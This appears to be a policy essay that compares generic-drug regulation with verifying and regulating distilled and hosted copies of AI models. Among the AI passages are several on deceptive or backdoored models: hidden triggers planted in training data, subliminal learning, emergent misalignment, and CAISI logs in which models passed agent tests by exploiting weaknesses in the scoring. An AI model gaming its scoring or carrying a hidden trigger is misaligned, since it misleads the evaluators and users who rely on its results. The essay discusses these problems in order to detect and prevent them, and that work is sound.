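There is stronger evidence that announcing a factory inspection affects what inspectors find. The FDA usually inspects American factories without warning, but foreign ones have had up to 12 weeks' notice, according to RAPS. In a working paper, Ball and colleagues compared announced and unannounced inspections of the same Indian factories. The odds of the worst rating were nearly 250% higher when inspectors arrived unannounced. If 10% of announced visits had ended in that rating, for example, about 28% of unannounced ones would have. Some of the gap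 could have another cause, such as factory conditions worsening between visits.

FDA made more unannounced visits to India and China in the 2026 fiscal year than in the previous one (RAPS, *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*). But it has struggled to keep inspectors. *Drug Safety* (2024), by Congress's audit office, GAO, counts 621 foreign and 444 domestic inspections in fiscal 2023, 36% fewer in total than in 2019. Inspection also achieves little if the regulator does not act on the results. *We Know Where Our Food and Clothes Are Made* (Nixdorf, Cenziper and colleagues, 2026) reports that FDA let banned factories keep sending some generics to the United States and did not tell the public. In November 2026 FDA announced that it would test more of the drugs already on sale, where previously it had tested only occasional samples (Roy, 2026, *FDA to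 Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns*).

### Is the tested model the one people use?

A company that offers a copied model only through its own online service could easily repeat Bolar's fraud by recognising a tester's account and forwarding the prompts to the original model. The tester would then compare the original with itself and find an excellent match, however large the sample.

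Even without fraud, the model tested for a published score can differ from the one people receive. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high ranking for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The ranking belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version Meta released for download ranked much lower when LMArena added it. Meta's announcement had mentioned the experimental version, but LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

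When Agarwal tested Kimi K3 through two services, he found that differences in the surrounding system can matter just as much. Evaluators therefore need to report the exact model file, its numerical precision, the standing instructions and any filters alongside a safety score.

For an open-weight model, much of this is easy to check. The tester can publish a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code calculated from the file that will almost certainly change if anyone alters a single number. Anyone who downloads the model can recalculate the code to confirm that the file is the same. It can be harder to tell which version a provider serves to its own users. For GLM-5.2, CAISI relied on a listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, to work out what Z.ai appeared to be serving.

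An outsider cannot calculate the hash of a file on someone else's server. The best substitute is an unannounced inspection, in which the tester opens ordinary customer accounts and repeats some of the tests at unpredictable times. Someone with access to the servers could also check which file is running and which filters are on. Hosts of the same open-weight model have an incentive like the one Ball describes for generics, because customers can compare prices much more easily than they can detect a lower-precision version.

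### Repeating the developer's tests

An independent tester should repeat some of the developer's own tests and add others that the developer did not choose. CAISI (2026) did both with DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek's published results made the model look about as capable as American models released two months earlier, while CAISI's results put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI did reproduce DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. The overall results differed mainly because the two used different tests, and CAISI had chosen its tests before seeing any results.

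| Test | Who can see the questions | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | CAISI only | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | A few outside groups | 63% | 46% |

DeepSeek scored within five points of Opus on the public tests in the table and trailed by 16 or 17 on the restricted ones. Its training data may have included the public questions, perhaps by accident, or the restricted tests may require skills it lacks. Secrecy probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because DeepSeek also trailed by 14 points on a set of hacking challenges that CAISI has since described as public.

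CAISI found a similar gap with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

These are gaps in ability, but developers can choose favourable safety tests too. A developer of the distilled students described earlier could have reported only their AdvBench scores, and anyone who reran AdvBench would have confirmed those reassuring scores.

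Testers also need to inspect their own work. CAISI used an AI tool to search the logs of its past agent tests, and people then checked the tool's findings. Some models had passed tasks by finding the solution instead of working it out, or by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring. A developer or laboratory that publishes only final scores could miss the same problem, so it should keep full logs and let an independent reviewer read them.

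### What a developer's records should contain

The records of a distilled model should let an inspector trace the teacher's behaviour from the first prompt to the released student. Most developers would already have much of this information, though perhaps not in a usable form.

| Record | What an inspector can learn |
|---|---|
| The student's starting model | Which refusals it already had, and whether it shares a starting point with the teacher |
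| Each teacher's version, instructions and settings | Which model to use as the reference, and whether anyone had changed its behaviour |
| The prompts sent to the teacher | Whether they included dangerous requests |
| All the teacher's replies, and the rule for discarding some | Whether filtering removed refusals |
| Later training, merging and compression | Which steps need a new safety test |
| Every safety test, including failures | Whether the developer retrained until one version passed |

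In the earlier example, the developer discards its teacher's refusals as poor answers. An inspector who counted refusals before and after filtering would see their share fall from 90% to zero. A behavioural test might find that the student complies too often, but it would not show why, and it would miss the problem entirely if it left out the kind of request the teacher refused.

Records can also reveal a hidden trigger. Suppose someone adds several hundred training examples in which the model leaks private data whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. A tester would have to guess the phrase, but an inspector could find it by searching the training data for groups of similar examples.

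Reading the training examples would not help an inspector detect subliminal learning, in which a teacher model passes traits to a student model through unrelated data. But the teacher's instructions and settings might reveal such a trait, and the inspector could then test the student for it.

### Checking each change

Zhejiang Huahai changed its process to make valsartan more cheaply, and AI developers compress models for the same reason. Before either kind of change, someone should ask what new fault it could cause and which test would detect it. The company's routine checks were not designed to detect NDMA, just as a general-knowledge exam does not test whether a compressed model still refuses dangerous requests.

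Not every change needs the full set of tests. If a developer retrains the model or lowers its precision, the weights change and the safety comparison should start again. A new filter or set of instructions also needs a safety test, because it can alter refusals without changing the weights. For an update to the software that runs the model, a short comparison of outputs may be enough, with more testing if they differ by more than the model's normal variation. Even these updates can matter, as with the apparent software bug that Kübler and colleagues found.

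The FDA told Zhejiang Huahai to compare its impurities regularly with those in its original application or in past batches. An AI developer could do the same by keeping the full results for the first version it tested and comparing each later version's results with them. It should also investigate results that make no sense, such as a sudden rise in empty replies, before rerunning the test. A second run might look normal by chance, and the odd result in the first could be a warning like the unexplained peak.

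### What the records cannot show

Nobody can yet tell how safe a model is from its training record alone. Chemists can often predict which impurities a reaction will produce, although they failed to predict NDMA. AI researchers have no theory for calculating from a million training examples how often the finished model will help someone build a weapon. If the examples contain no refusals, they did not teach the student to refuse, but the student may have kept that behaviour from its starting model. Even identical data can produce different students when the random choices in training differ. Testers can use the records to decide where to look, but they still have to run the model.

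A developer can also falsify its records, as Ranbaxy did. Inspectors can make this harder by comparing the records with someone else's. For example, a developer might say it collected 10,000 answers from Claude when Anthropic's logs show millions. An inspector could also load a saved version of the student from partway through training, repeat a short stretch of training with the recorded data, and check that the result closely matches the next saved version. This would take much less computing than repeating the whole run, but it would check only the part the inspector chose, and small numerical differences between computers could prevent an exact match.

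The hardest records to obtain are those showing how the teacher, the model being copied, was trained. A company that distils a rival's closed model can record every answer it receives, but it has no records of the rival's training process. If the teacher has a hidden trait, even an honest copying company may be unable to find it in its own files. A full inspection would need records from both companies, and a rival that never agreed to the copying has little reason to share its own.

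## Monitoring copies after release and withdrawing bad ones

Tests and inspections before approval can miss a fault, as they did with generic bupropion, so FDA keeps checking generics after they go on sale. Patients, doctors and manufacturers send it reports of side effects and of drugs that don't seem to work. Manufacturers must also tell FDA when they change how they make a drug. They need approval in advance for a major change, but can describe a minor one in their annual report.

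If a generic no longer appears to match the original, FDA can change its equivalence rating. A pharmacist can supply an AB-rated generic when a doctor has prescribed the brand. If FDA changes the rating from AB to BX, doctors can still prescribe the generic, but FDA no longer recommends that pharmacists substitute it automatically.

A recall removes particular packages from sale. In June 2026 the manufacturer Lannett recalled one batch (1,392 bottles) of a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) because of a labelling mix-up, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *ADHD Medication Recalled Due to Incorrect Labeling* (2026). Pharmacies use the batch number to identify which bottles to return. FDA can also withdraw its approval of a generic, after which the company can no longer sell it.

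### The generic versions of Concerta

Concerta is another ADHD drug. Its tablet releases some of the stimulant methylphenidate at once and the rest over the day, so one morning tablet replaces three separate doses. FDA approved a generic version from Mallinckrodt in December 2012 and another from Kudco, later called Kremers Urban, in July 2013. Both had passed the tests FDA recommended at the time.

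Mallinckrodt's tablet went on sale in March 2013. By May, FDA was receiving reports that it did not work well enough, particularly later in the day, according to FDA's *Mallinckrodt Pharmaceuticals; Proposal To Withdraw Approval of an Abbreviated New Drug Application* (2016). FDA's *Questions and Answers Regarding Methylphenidate Hydrochloride Extended Release Tablets (generic Concerta)* records nearly 200 reports of insufficient effect for Mallinckrodt's tablet by June 2014, and more than 100 for Kudco's.

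A team of FDA doctors, pharmacists and chemists first met to discuss Mallinckrodt's tablet in December 2013. FDA tested the tablet in its laboratories and reanalysed the study used to approve it. The largest difference from Concerta came ten hours after the dose. A simulation based on that study predicted that the generic would be, on average, about 21% less effective at that point. Predictions for individual patients ranged from 44% less effective to 9% more effective, so some people might not have noticed any problem.

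In November 2014 FDA changed both generics' ratings from AB to BX. It also published a revised test and gave the companies six months to pass it or withdraw their products, but neither company did. Pink Sheet's *Concerta Generics Suit Could Illuminate FDA Bioequivalence Decision-making* reports that Mallinckrodt sued to recover its AB rating, arguing that FDA's method was flawed.

FDA also paid for its own crossover study of Mallinckrodt's tablet, which 24 healthy volunteers completed. Between 7 and 12 hours after the dose, the tablet delivered about a third less of the drug than Concerta. The confidence interval for exposure in that period ran from 61.0% to 70.5% of Concerta's, far below the 80% limit. Every other measure passed, so the two products would have counted as equivalent in a study that left this one out.

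FDA proposed withdrawing both approvals in October 2016, but the companies had a right to ask for a hearing first. Lannett, which by then owned the Kremers product, said it remained confident that its tablets were safe and effective. FDA granted Kremers a hearing only in August 2026 (Craven, 2026, *This Week at FDA*).

FDA changed the rating about 18 months after the first complaints and proposed the withdrawals after 41 months. The Kremers case was still open after 13 years. The delay was less dangerous than it would have been with a toxic drug, because FDA had found no serious safety concerns with either product (*Methylphenidate Hydrochloride Extended Release Tablets (generic Concerta) made by Mallinckrodt and Kudco*, 2016). Changing the rating was much faster than withdrawing approval because FDA could do it without a hearing, and it limited the problem by discouraging automatic substitution.

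### Why the complaints were hard to interpret

So many people took the two generics that a few hundred complaints alone proved little. Another company, Actavis, sold an "authorized generic", which was Concerta itself in different packaging, and this gave FDA a good comparison. FDA found 88 reports of treatment failure per 100,000 person-years of use for Mallinckrodt's tablet, compared with 7.0 for the authorized generic.

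The number of reports depends on how often a drug fails and on how often people report a failure:

reported rate = failure rate × share of failures reported

If the two drugs failed equally often, Mallinckrodt's patients would have to be more than 12 times as likely to report a failure. That seems unlikely, but the comparison isn't perfect. The authorized generic looks exactly like Concerta, so some patients may not have noticed the switch and so would have had no reason to expect a worse result.

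Expectations can change how people feel on a drug. In an experiment reported in *Not so great expectations* (Humphreys, Lin and colleagues, 2025), healthy volunteers used a salt-water nasal spray that they believed contained the hormone oxytocin. Some bottles had a low price ($2.43) or a complicated name on the label, as a generic might, and others had a high price ($30.33) or a simple name. People with the generic-style labels reported more of the side effects that the researchers had warned them about. The effect was modest, and the study did not measure whether a treatment seemed to stop working.

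Fife, Cepeda and colleagues (2018), in *Medication changes after switching from CONCERTA® brand methylphenidate HCl to a generic*, looked for such an effect in insurance records. All of them worked for Concerta's maker or its sister companies. They compared 124 patients who had switched from Concerta to one of the two disputed generics with 608 who had switched to the authorized generic. Within 60 days, 24.6% of the first group had gone back to Concerta, and so had 19.7% of the second, even though their new tablet was identical to the brand.

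Expectations may not explain all of those returns. *Analysis of patients' request to switch from a generic drug* examined 3,378 pharmacy enquiries about generics and found that 48.5% arose because the pharmacy had no stock of the generic and wanted to supply the original. Another 45.6% came from patients who wanted the original, and among them, giving no reason was more common than giving any particular reason.

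Fife and colleagues also counted patients who stopped treatment, added another ADHD drug or changed their use of short-acting methylphenidate. Together with those who went back to Concerta, they made up 39.5% of patients on the disputed generics and 32.9% of those on the authorized generic. The ratio was 1.20 (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.54), so the study did not detect a difference but could not rule out a rate 54% higher with the disputed generics. FDA's blood-level study was much more informative, because a volunteer's opinion of generics is unlikely to affect the amount of methylphenidate in their blood.

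Most generics do well in comparisons of this kind. *Comparative effectiveness of generic and brand-name medication use* compared ordinary generics of eight drugs with authorized generics, to account for patients' expectations. In 15 of 16 comparisons, patients on the ordinary generic did at least as well as those on the authorized one.

### How a new warning reaches the copies

Some of a drug's risks become clear only after years of use. In the United States, a generic's label must match the original's, with a few exceptions. Once FDA has approved a new warning for the original, it expects generic makers to add the warning as soon as possible, according to an agency presentation. FDA used to notify these companies of label changes, but later told them to check for most changes themselves, as The Tan Sheet's *Revisions for generic drug labeling* explains. If the original is no longer available,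 a company can propose new wording based on similar drugs' labels, published research and reports from patients, according to FDAnews' *FDA spells out procedure for ANDA labeling changes without a reference drug*.

This rule spreads a warning to every copy, but it also prevents a generic's maker from adding one first. In *PLIVA v. Mensing*, two patients who had taken generic metoclopramide, a stomach drug, claimed that its manufacturers knew or should have known that long-term use carried a high risk of a severe movement disorder, and had not warned patients adequately. The U.S. Supreme Court (2011) ruled that the patients could not sue under state law, because federal rules barred the manufacturers from strengthening their labels independently. The maker of a brand-name drug can add a warning before FDA approves it, so a patient's right to sue could depend on which version the pharmacist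 supplied. FDA (2013) proposed letting generic makers update their labels in the same way, but later dropped the plan, according to BioWorld's *US FDA proposes updates to 21-year-old ANDA labeling guidance*.

No official list links copied AI models to their originals. If Anthropic discovered that a version of Claude had a hidden tendency to cheat, it could tell its customers, but not every developer that had secretly trained a model on Claude's answers, because it would not know who they all were. A public register of each model's teachers and starting model would help, at least with developers willing to use it. The teacher's developer could then tell those developers which versions had the flaw and give them a test for it.

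The student's developer should run that test before warning its own users, because the student may not share the flaw. In the experiments on subliminal learning, hidden traits passed mainly between models with the same starting weights. A student can also have flaws that its teacher lacks, such as weaker refusals. Requiring every student to carry the same warnings as its teacher would therefore be a mistake. *Mensing* is a good argument for making the developer of a copy responsible for its own warnings, and free to issue them before the teacher's developer does.

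### Investigating incidents with models

An incident report should name the host and identify the model version and set-up as precisely as a published safety score should. The FDA had to advise patients who didn't know which company made their methylphenidate to ask the pharmacy. Someone using a chatbot inside another company's app may find it harder to learn which model produced an answer.

Investigators also need to know how much people use each model. If one host receives 40 complaints and another receives 10, the first may have four times as many customers. Hosts can count conversations on their own servers, but nobody can count how often people use a model they run privately.

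Users who know they have a cheap copy may be quicker to blame it for a bad answer, just as patients may blame a generic. This is easier to check with a model than with a drug, because an investigator can send the same prompt to the copy and the original many times, then ask people to judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. A host that wants to investigate complaints therefore has to record the prompt, the settings and the model version, with suitable privacy protection.

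Changes to a model after release are harder to track than changes to a drug. Mallinckrodt would know if it altered its own tablet, but the developer of an open-weight model may never learn that someone else has fine-tuned it, compressed it or put it on a new host. Whoever offers the changed model should repeat the safety comparison with the original, publish the result, and give the changed model its own version name so that investigators do not attribute its failures to the original.

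### Checking which model a host is running

Hosts may change a model without telling customers, so outsiders need a way to detect changes. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao and colleagues proposed a statistical test and tried it on commercial services. The tester sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the host and to a trusted copy of the published weights. The test then estimates whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model.

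One version uses a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which depends on how similar pairs of answers are:

MMD² = *A* + *B* − 2*C*

Here *A* is the average similarity between two answers from the trusted copy, *B* is the average similarity between two answers from the host, and *C* is the average similarity between one answer from each. A simple measure of similarity is the share of positions at which two texts have the same character or token. If the host is running the same model, *A*, *B* and *C* should be about equal and the result should be close to zero.

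Suppose the trusted copy opens with "Sorry" 60% of the time and the host's model does so 20% of the time, like the teacher and student in the earlier example, and both otherwise open with "Sure". Counting only the first word, *A* is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52, *B* is 0.68 and *C* is 0.44, so MMD² is 0.32. The tester can compare two batches of answers from the trusted copy to see how large a value chance alone would produce.

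This method needs only written answers, so any customer can use it. *DiFR* (2025) describes a later test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one answer per prompt from the host and typically 100 from the trusted copy. The test scores each answer by how highly the trusted copy ranks its tokens, then finds where the host's score falls among the others. If the models are the same, every position is equally likely, so a host whose answers keep landing near one end is probably running something else. *DiFR* contrasts both tests with checks in which the tester and the host share a random seed. Sharing a seed lets the tester check particular answers as well as the overall pattern.

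A mismatch does not prove that a service is less safe, because the host may have added a filter that blocks dangerous answers. A match on everyday prompts is also weak evidence about how the service handles dangerous ones. These tests cannot show whether a distilled student is a good copy, since its answers should differ somewhat from its teacher's. They are most useful as a signal to repeat the safety tests.

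Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% error rate would wrongly flag an unchanged model at least once in 93% of years (1 − 0.95⁵²). Lowering the error rate to 0.1% would reduce that to about 5%, but each test would need more answers to detect a real change.

### Withdrawing a hosted copy, and limiting the harm from open weights

A company that offers a copy only through its own servers can switch it off for every customer at once, go back to an earlier version or add a filter. Any of these is much faster than collecting tablets from pharmacies. But if other companies host the same weights, each has to act separately, and any that refuses can keep selling access.

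Nobody can recall open weights that people have already downloaded. Lannett knew how many bottles it had to recover, and any it missed would expire in April 2027. An open-weight developer doesn't know where all the copies of its model are, and the files never expire. The developer can release a safer version, but users can keep the old one, and CAISI warns that they can remove the safeguards from either.

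The developer can still warn users. The warning should identify the affected files by their cryptographic hashes and explain what can go wrong. It should sometimes leave out the prompt that triggers the fault, because a published jailbreak will keep working on every old copy of an open-weight model, whereas a hosted service could block it.

Websites that distribute models can delist a bad one, and cloud companies can stop hosting it. Existing copies will remain, but fewer people will download the model unaware of the problem. A less drastic option resembles the BX rating. Services that automatically send requests to the cheapest host or model could stop substituting the flagged copy for the original, while still letting customers choose it.

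Large buyers can also write procurement rules. A hospital could require its suppliers to name the exact model they use, retest it after any change, and replace it within a fixed time if a serious flaw appears. This can protect patients even if the model remains available elsewhere.

None of these measures will stop an attacker who wants the dangerous version and has already saved it. If the main risk of an open-weight copy is that it could help someone build a weapon, the developer has to check for that risk before releasing it.

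## Who can require the check, and what access it needs

A generic-drug company runs a bioequivalence study because it cannot sell the drug without one. As of December 2026, no American or European authority can require a similar study from a company that distils a model.

### What makes the drug check enforceable

FDA doesn't have to show that an unapproved generic is dangerous, because selling it is illegal until the maker has proved its case. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires approval before a company releases an AI model, though the American government has come close in practice. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI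 limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats this as de facto licensing. These measures probably give the government more power over original American models than over foreign copies, since export controls are of little use against a Chinese company that publishes its own weights.

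FDA also publishes a list of approved drugs, the Orange Book, where a generic company can look up the product it must test against and the patents on it. No such list exists for AI models. A bill before the US Senate would create a public list of companies that extracted abilities from American models, but that list is meant for punishing the companies, and a tester could not use it to find out which version of Claude to compare with Kimi K3.

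FDA inspectors can enter a drug factory and read its records, and a company that refuses them risks having its drugs treated as adulterated. The EU has had a partial equivalent since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that, under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information about a model, evaluate the model and seek its recall. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission says it will normally try talks with the developer first.

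A generic drug's maker also has the right to copy the original once its patents and exclusivity have run out. Anyone can copy an open-weight model straight away if its licence allows it, but a developer's ban on training with a closed model's answers has no expiry date. This affects safety as well as competition, because a company that copies lawfully can show an inspector its records, while one that copies secretly would be giving the inspector evidence against itself.

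### How European law treats copies

The EU AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, wherever the company is based. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it generates language and took more than 10²³ calculations to train. The provider must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though some open-weight models are exempt from the documentation duty. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses "systemic risk". Only providers of systemic-risk models must test them for dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents.

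A company that changes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change takes more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning will fall below this threshold. The threshold is not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on it.

Changes far below the limit can weaken refusals, as training on about 15,000 everyday answers did in the chat-format experiment. The Commission estimates training computing as 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. If the student has three billion parameters and each answer is 300 tokens long, that training takes about 8 × 10¹⁶ calculations. For a starting model that only just counts as general-purpose, the limit would be about 3 × 10²², or about 400,000 times as much. Quantization involves little or no training,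 so a company that offers a 4-bit version would almost never reach the limit either.

A student trained from scratch counts as a new model, and whoever offers it in the EU under their own name has the full duties of a provider. When checking the student against the systemic-risk threshold, the developer counts the computing used to train it and to generate the teacher's answers, including discarded ones, but does not have to count the computing used to train the teacher. Suppose a student has 30 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ calculations. Generating 100 billion of those tokens with a trillion-parameter teacher would add roughly 0.2 × 10²⁴. The total would be less than a third of the threshold, even if the teacher took ten times the threshold to train.

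The Commission can still designate such a model as posing a systemic risk based on its capabilities. Unless it does, the developer has no duty under these rules to test whether the model refuses dangerous requests. A threshold based on computing is a poor way to catch distilled models, because developers distil partly to get the same ability with less computing.

### What American law covers

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarise the results for each new model. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so the law would not require a test for leaking patients' records.

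An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act went further, also covering models distilled from such systems if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that definition with one almost identical to California's. The change leaves distilled models out, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* confirms. The governor signed the amendment in March, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the law's starting date as 1 January 2027.

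Neither state exempts a distilled model whose own training uses more than 10²⁶ calculations, but a cheaply distilled model is unlikely to use that many. A company that only fine-tunes or compresses another developer's frontier model also seems to fall outside both laws, because they define a frontier developer by the computing that the developer itself used.

California's legislators expected this gap, noting that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, a state department must recommend whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered. This counts against a distillation clause, because outsiders can rarely prove that a developer copied a model.

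Three broad federal proposals were pending in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act is closest to drug law, because it would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsor has since revised, set a test of whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. That test would apply to the model itself and would not require an original for comparison.

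Other bills deal with distillation directly. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) passed committee 43–0 in April, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. It would have the government investigate foreign copying, name the companies responsible and authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In August, four senators introduced a similar bill, the U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026), which contains no safety test for copies. In October, members of both parties proposed having NIST write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

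### Getting access to the original

Comparing a copy with its original requires sending the original thousands of requests. A company that distilled a closed model may have no permitted way to do this. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Chinese companies of breaking American developers' terms of use and using resellers to get around regional restrictions.

Even an ordinary paying customer could fall under the BLADE Act's definition of an extraction attack, which includes using a model's outputs to develop or improve another model when the terms forbid it. If a company tested the original, found that its own copy refused less often and retrained the copy to close the gap, that would arguably fit the definition, even though the company would be making its model safer.

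Technical defences can also hinder testers. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic now tries to make Claude's reasoning harder to extract by stopping users from modifying the conversation history. Depending on how the restriction works, it could also prevent tests like Kaya's, which supplied the first words of a harmful answer and let the model continue.

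Some makers of brand-name drugs once blocked generics in a similar way, by refusing to sell samples. Several of the drugs had safety programmes that limited who could buy them, and the makers cited those limits as a reason for refusing. The CREATES Act of 2019 lets a generic company sue if it cannot buy enough of the original on commercially reasonable terms. If a safety programme restricts the drug, the company first needs FDA's authorisation to obtain it. A court can order the sale and award legal costs. If the original's maker had no legitimate business reason for the delay, the court can also make it pay up to the revenue it earned from the drug during that time.

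A similar right for AI companies would be harder to defend. A generic company wants samples of a drug that it can lawfully copy, now or later, whereas a distiller would be asking a rival to help with copying that the rival forbids. The distiller could also train on the rival's answers. A test that collected ten answers to each of 3,000 requests would produce 30,000 examples, almost three times as many as the Shanghai researchers used to train their Qwen model.

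An independent laboratory could solve much of this problem. It would send both models the same test requests and tell the copy's developer only which ones each model passed. The developer would learn where its copy fell short without receiving any text to train on. The right of access could therefore belong to approved laboratories instead of copiers. CAISI and UK AISI already do similar work, though neither has a CREATES-style right to sue for access.

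### What altered answers could do to a copy

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers "subtly alter" their models' answers to suspected distillers, to make copying less worthwhile. A practical reason to do this secretly is that an open refusal may achieve little, since the agencies say the Chinese companies automatically switch to another route when a developer blocks them.

When a developer alters answers as a defence, the effect on the copy's safety is unknown. None of the distillation experiments described earlier used such answers, so the possibilities below are inferences.

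The best outcome would be a less capable copy, which would be less useful to an attacker. But its ordinary users would also get the errors. If the altered answers contain faulty code or wrong drug doses, the copy may repeat them to programmers and patients who had nothing to do with the copying.

Faulty answers might also damage the student's behaviour more widely. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on code with undisclosed security flaws, and it then gave some harmful answers to unrelated questions. This did not happen when the training prompts asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer-security class. Subtly altered answers would resemble the undisclosed flaws, since their faults would also be hidden. But a small share of them, mixed with millions of good answers, might have no such effect.

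Distillers may respond to altered answers by filtering more heavily. The agencies say the companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A stricter filter could also remove more of the teacher's refusals.

Altered answers could also distort an honest safety test, because a tester's traffic looks much like a distiller's. The BLADE Act lists large volumes, regular patterns and a focus on particular abilities as signs of extraction, and a test of 3,000 harmful requests could show all of them. If the original complies with 2% of those requests but the altered answers make the rate look like 1%, a copy that also complies with 2% would seem to comply twice as often as the original. The same problem would arise if a drug maker sold altered tablets to generic companies that needed them for comparison.

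Developers that follow the agencies' advice should therefore give registered testers unaltered answers and record which answers they alter. They should also avoid altering answers on subjects such as medicine, where a copied error could injure someone.

### Deterring or licensing copies

The bills on distillation would reduce the danger from copies by penalising copying. Under the BLADE Act, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to identify foreign companies that had extracted abilities from closed American models. It would then restrict exports to them, and the president would freeze any of their assets under American jurisdiction. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, argues that the House bill would give the United States more time to develop its own models safely. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) adds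 that existing law is probably too weak to stop industrial-scale copying.

Deterrence has a serious weakness as a safety measure, because it depends on whether the copier had permission. Under the BLADE Act, an unauthorised student could bring sanctions whether or not it had kept its teacher's refusals, and a student trained with permission would be lawful even if it had lost them all. The Center for Data Innovation objects that the House bill's definition relies too heavily on companies' terms of service. The threat of sanctions also gives a developer another reason to hide which teacher it used, which a checker needs to know. There is little evidence yet on whether sanctions would deter anyone. Zhou reports that, as of October, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its export blacklist over distillation.

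A developer could instead license others to distil its model, on condition that they keep records and pass agreed safety tests. The BLADE Act allows this, because it does not count training that the owner authorises as an attack. A licensed copier could openly test its model against the original, and an inspector could see both companies' records.

But the owner has little reason to license a rival, and could use the safety test to keep competitors out. Generic drug makers don't face this problem because they don't need the original maker's consent once exclusivity ends. Lawmakers could force AI developers to grant licences after a fixed period, but the right length would be hard to choose. The best open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about four months, so after a few years the right to copy a model might be worth very little.

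### Releasing small research versions

*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving researchers a substitute for the original. A developer that released a leading model would have one to three months to publish a version with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, trained on the same data and then distilled from the large model. Outsiders could look for safety problems in the small version, and the developer could apply their solutions to the large one.

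The proposal cites the Hatch-Waxman Act as a precedent for balancing public access with private reward. The comparison is loose, because a generic manufacturer does not receive the original drug's recipe or a reduced version of the drug.

The cost estimate of about $93,000 for an eight-billion-parameter model also looks too low. It covers 5,700 hours of chip time for the initial training, which is enough for about 210 billion tokens on the Commission's assumptions for Nvidia's H100 chip. One of the small models in the Commission's examples was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Training the research version on that much text would cost about $12 million at the same hourly price. A leading developer could still afford this, but it is a much bigger demand.

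The strongest objection is that a small model may not behave like the large one. Upadhyay and colleagues, who all work at the AI company Martian, acknowledge this risk but cite experiments in which researchers found a way to suppress a hidden trigger in one model and transferred it to others, where the trigger worked less than 5% of the time instead of nearly always. In the experiments of this kind that they describe, however, the larger model had at most eight times as many parameters as the smaller one. Under their proposal, the original would have 20 to 200 times as many. Even the FDA's much smaller extrapolation, from one strength of bupropion to another, was wrong for two of the five generics.

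The small version would also be a distilled copy, possibly with weaker refusals than its teacher. It could help researchers develop tests and understand how safeguards work, but a tester should not use it as the reference when checking another company's copy.

### One standard for every model

A regulator could also apply the same safety standard to every model, regardless of its origin. Nobody would have to prove copying or obtain the original. The standard would also cover independently rebuilt models and catch a copy that matched a dangerous original.

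The main objection is cost. If every distilled model, compressed file and hosted version needed the full set of tests, small developers might give up, much as the cost of repeating trials kept many generics off the market before 1984. California's legislators gave a similar reason for limiting their law to frontier AI. Most kinds of harm also have no agreed pass mark.

A regulator could reduce the cost by testing for dangerous abilities first and requiring the full safety tests only for models that score above a set level. A capable student model would then need the full tests even if its training budget was small. The first test would need to be cheap enough to run on many models, and separate rules would have to cover harms such as privacy leaks, which even weak models can cause.

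## What generic competition did to drug research

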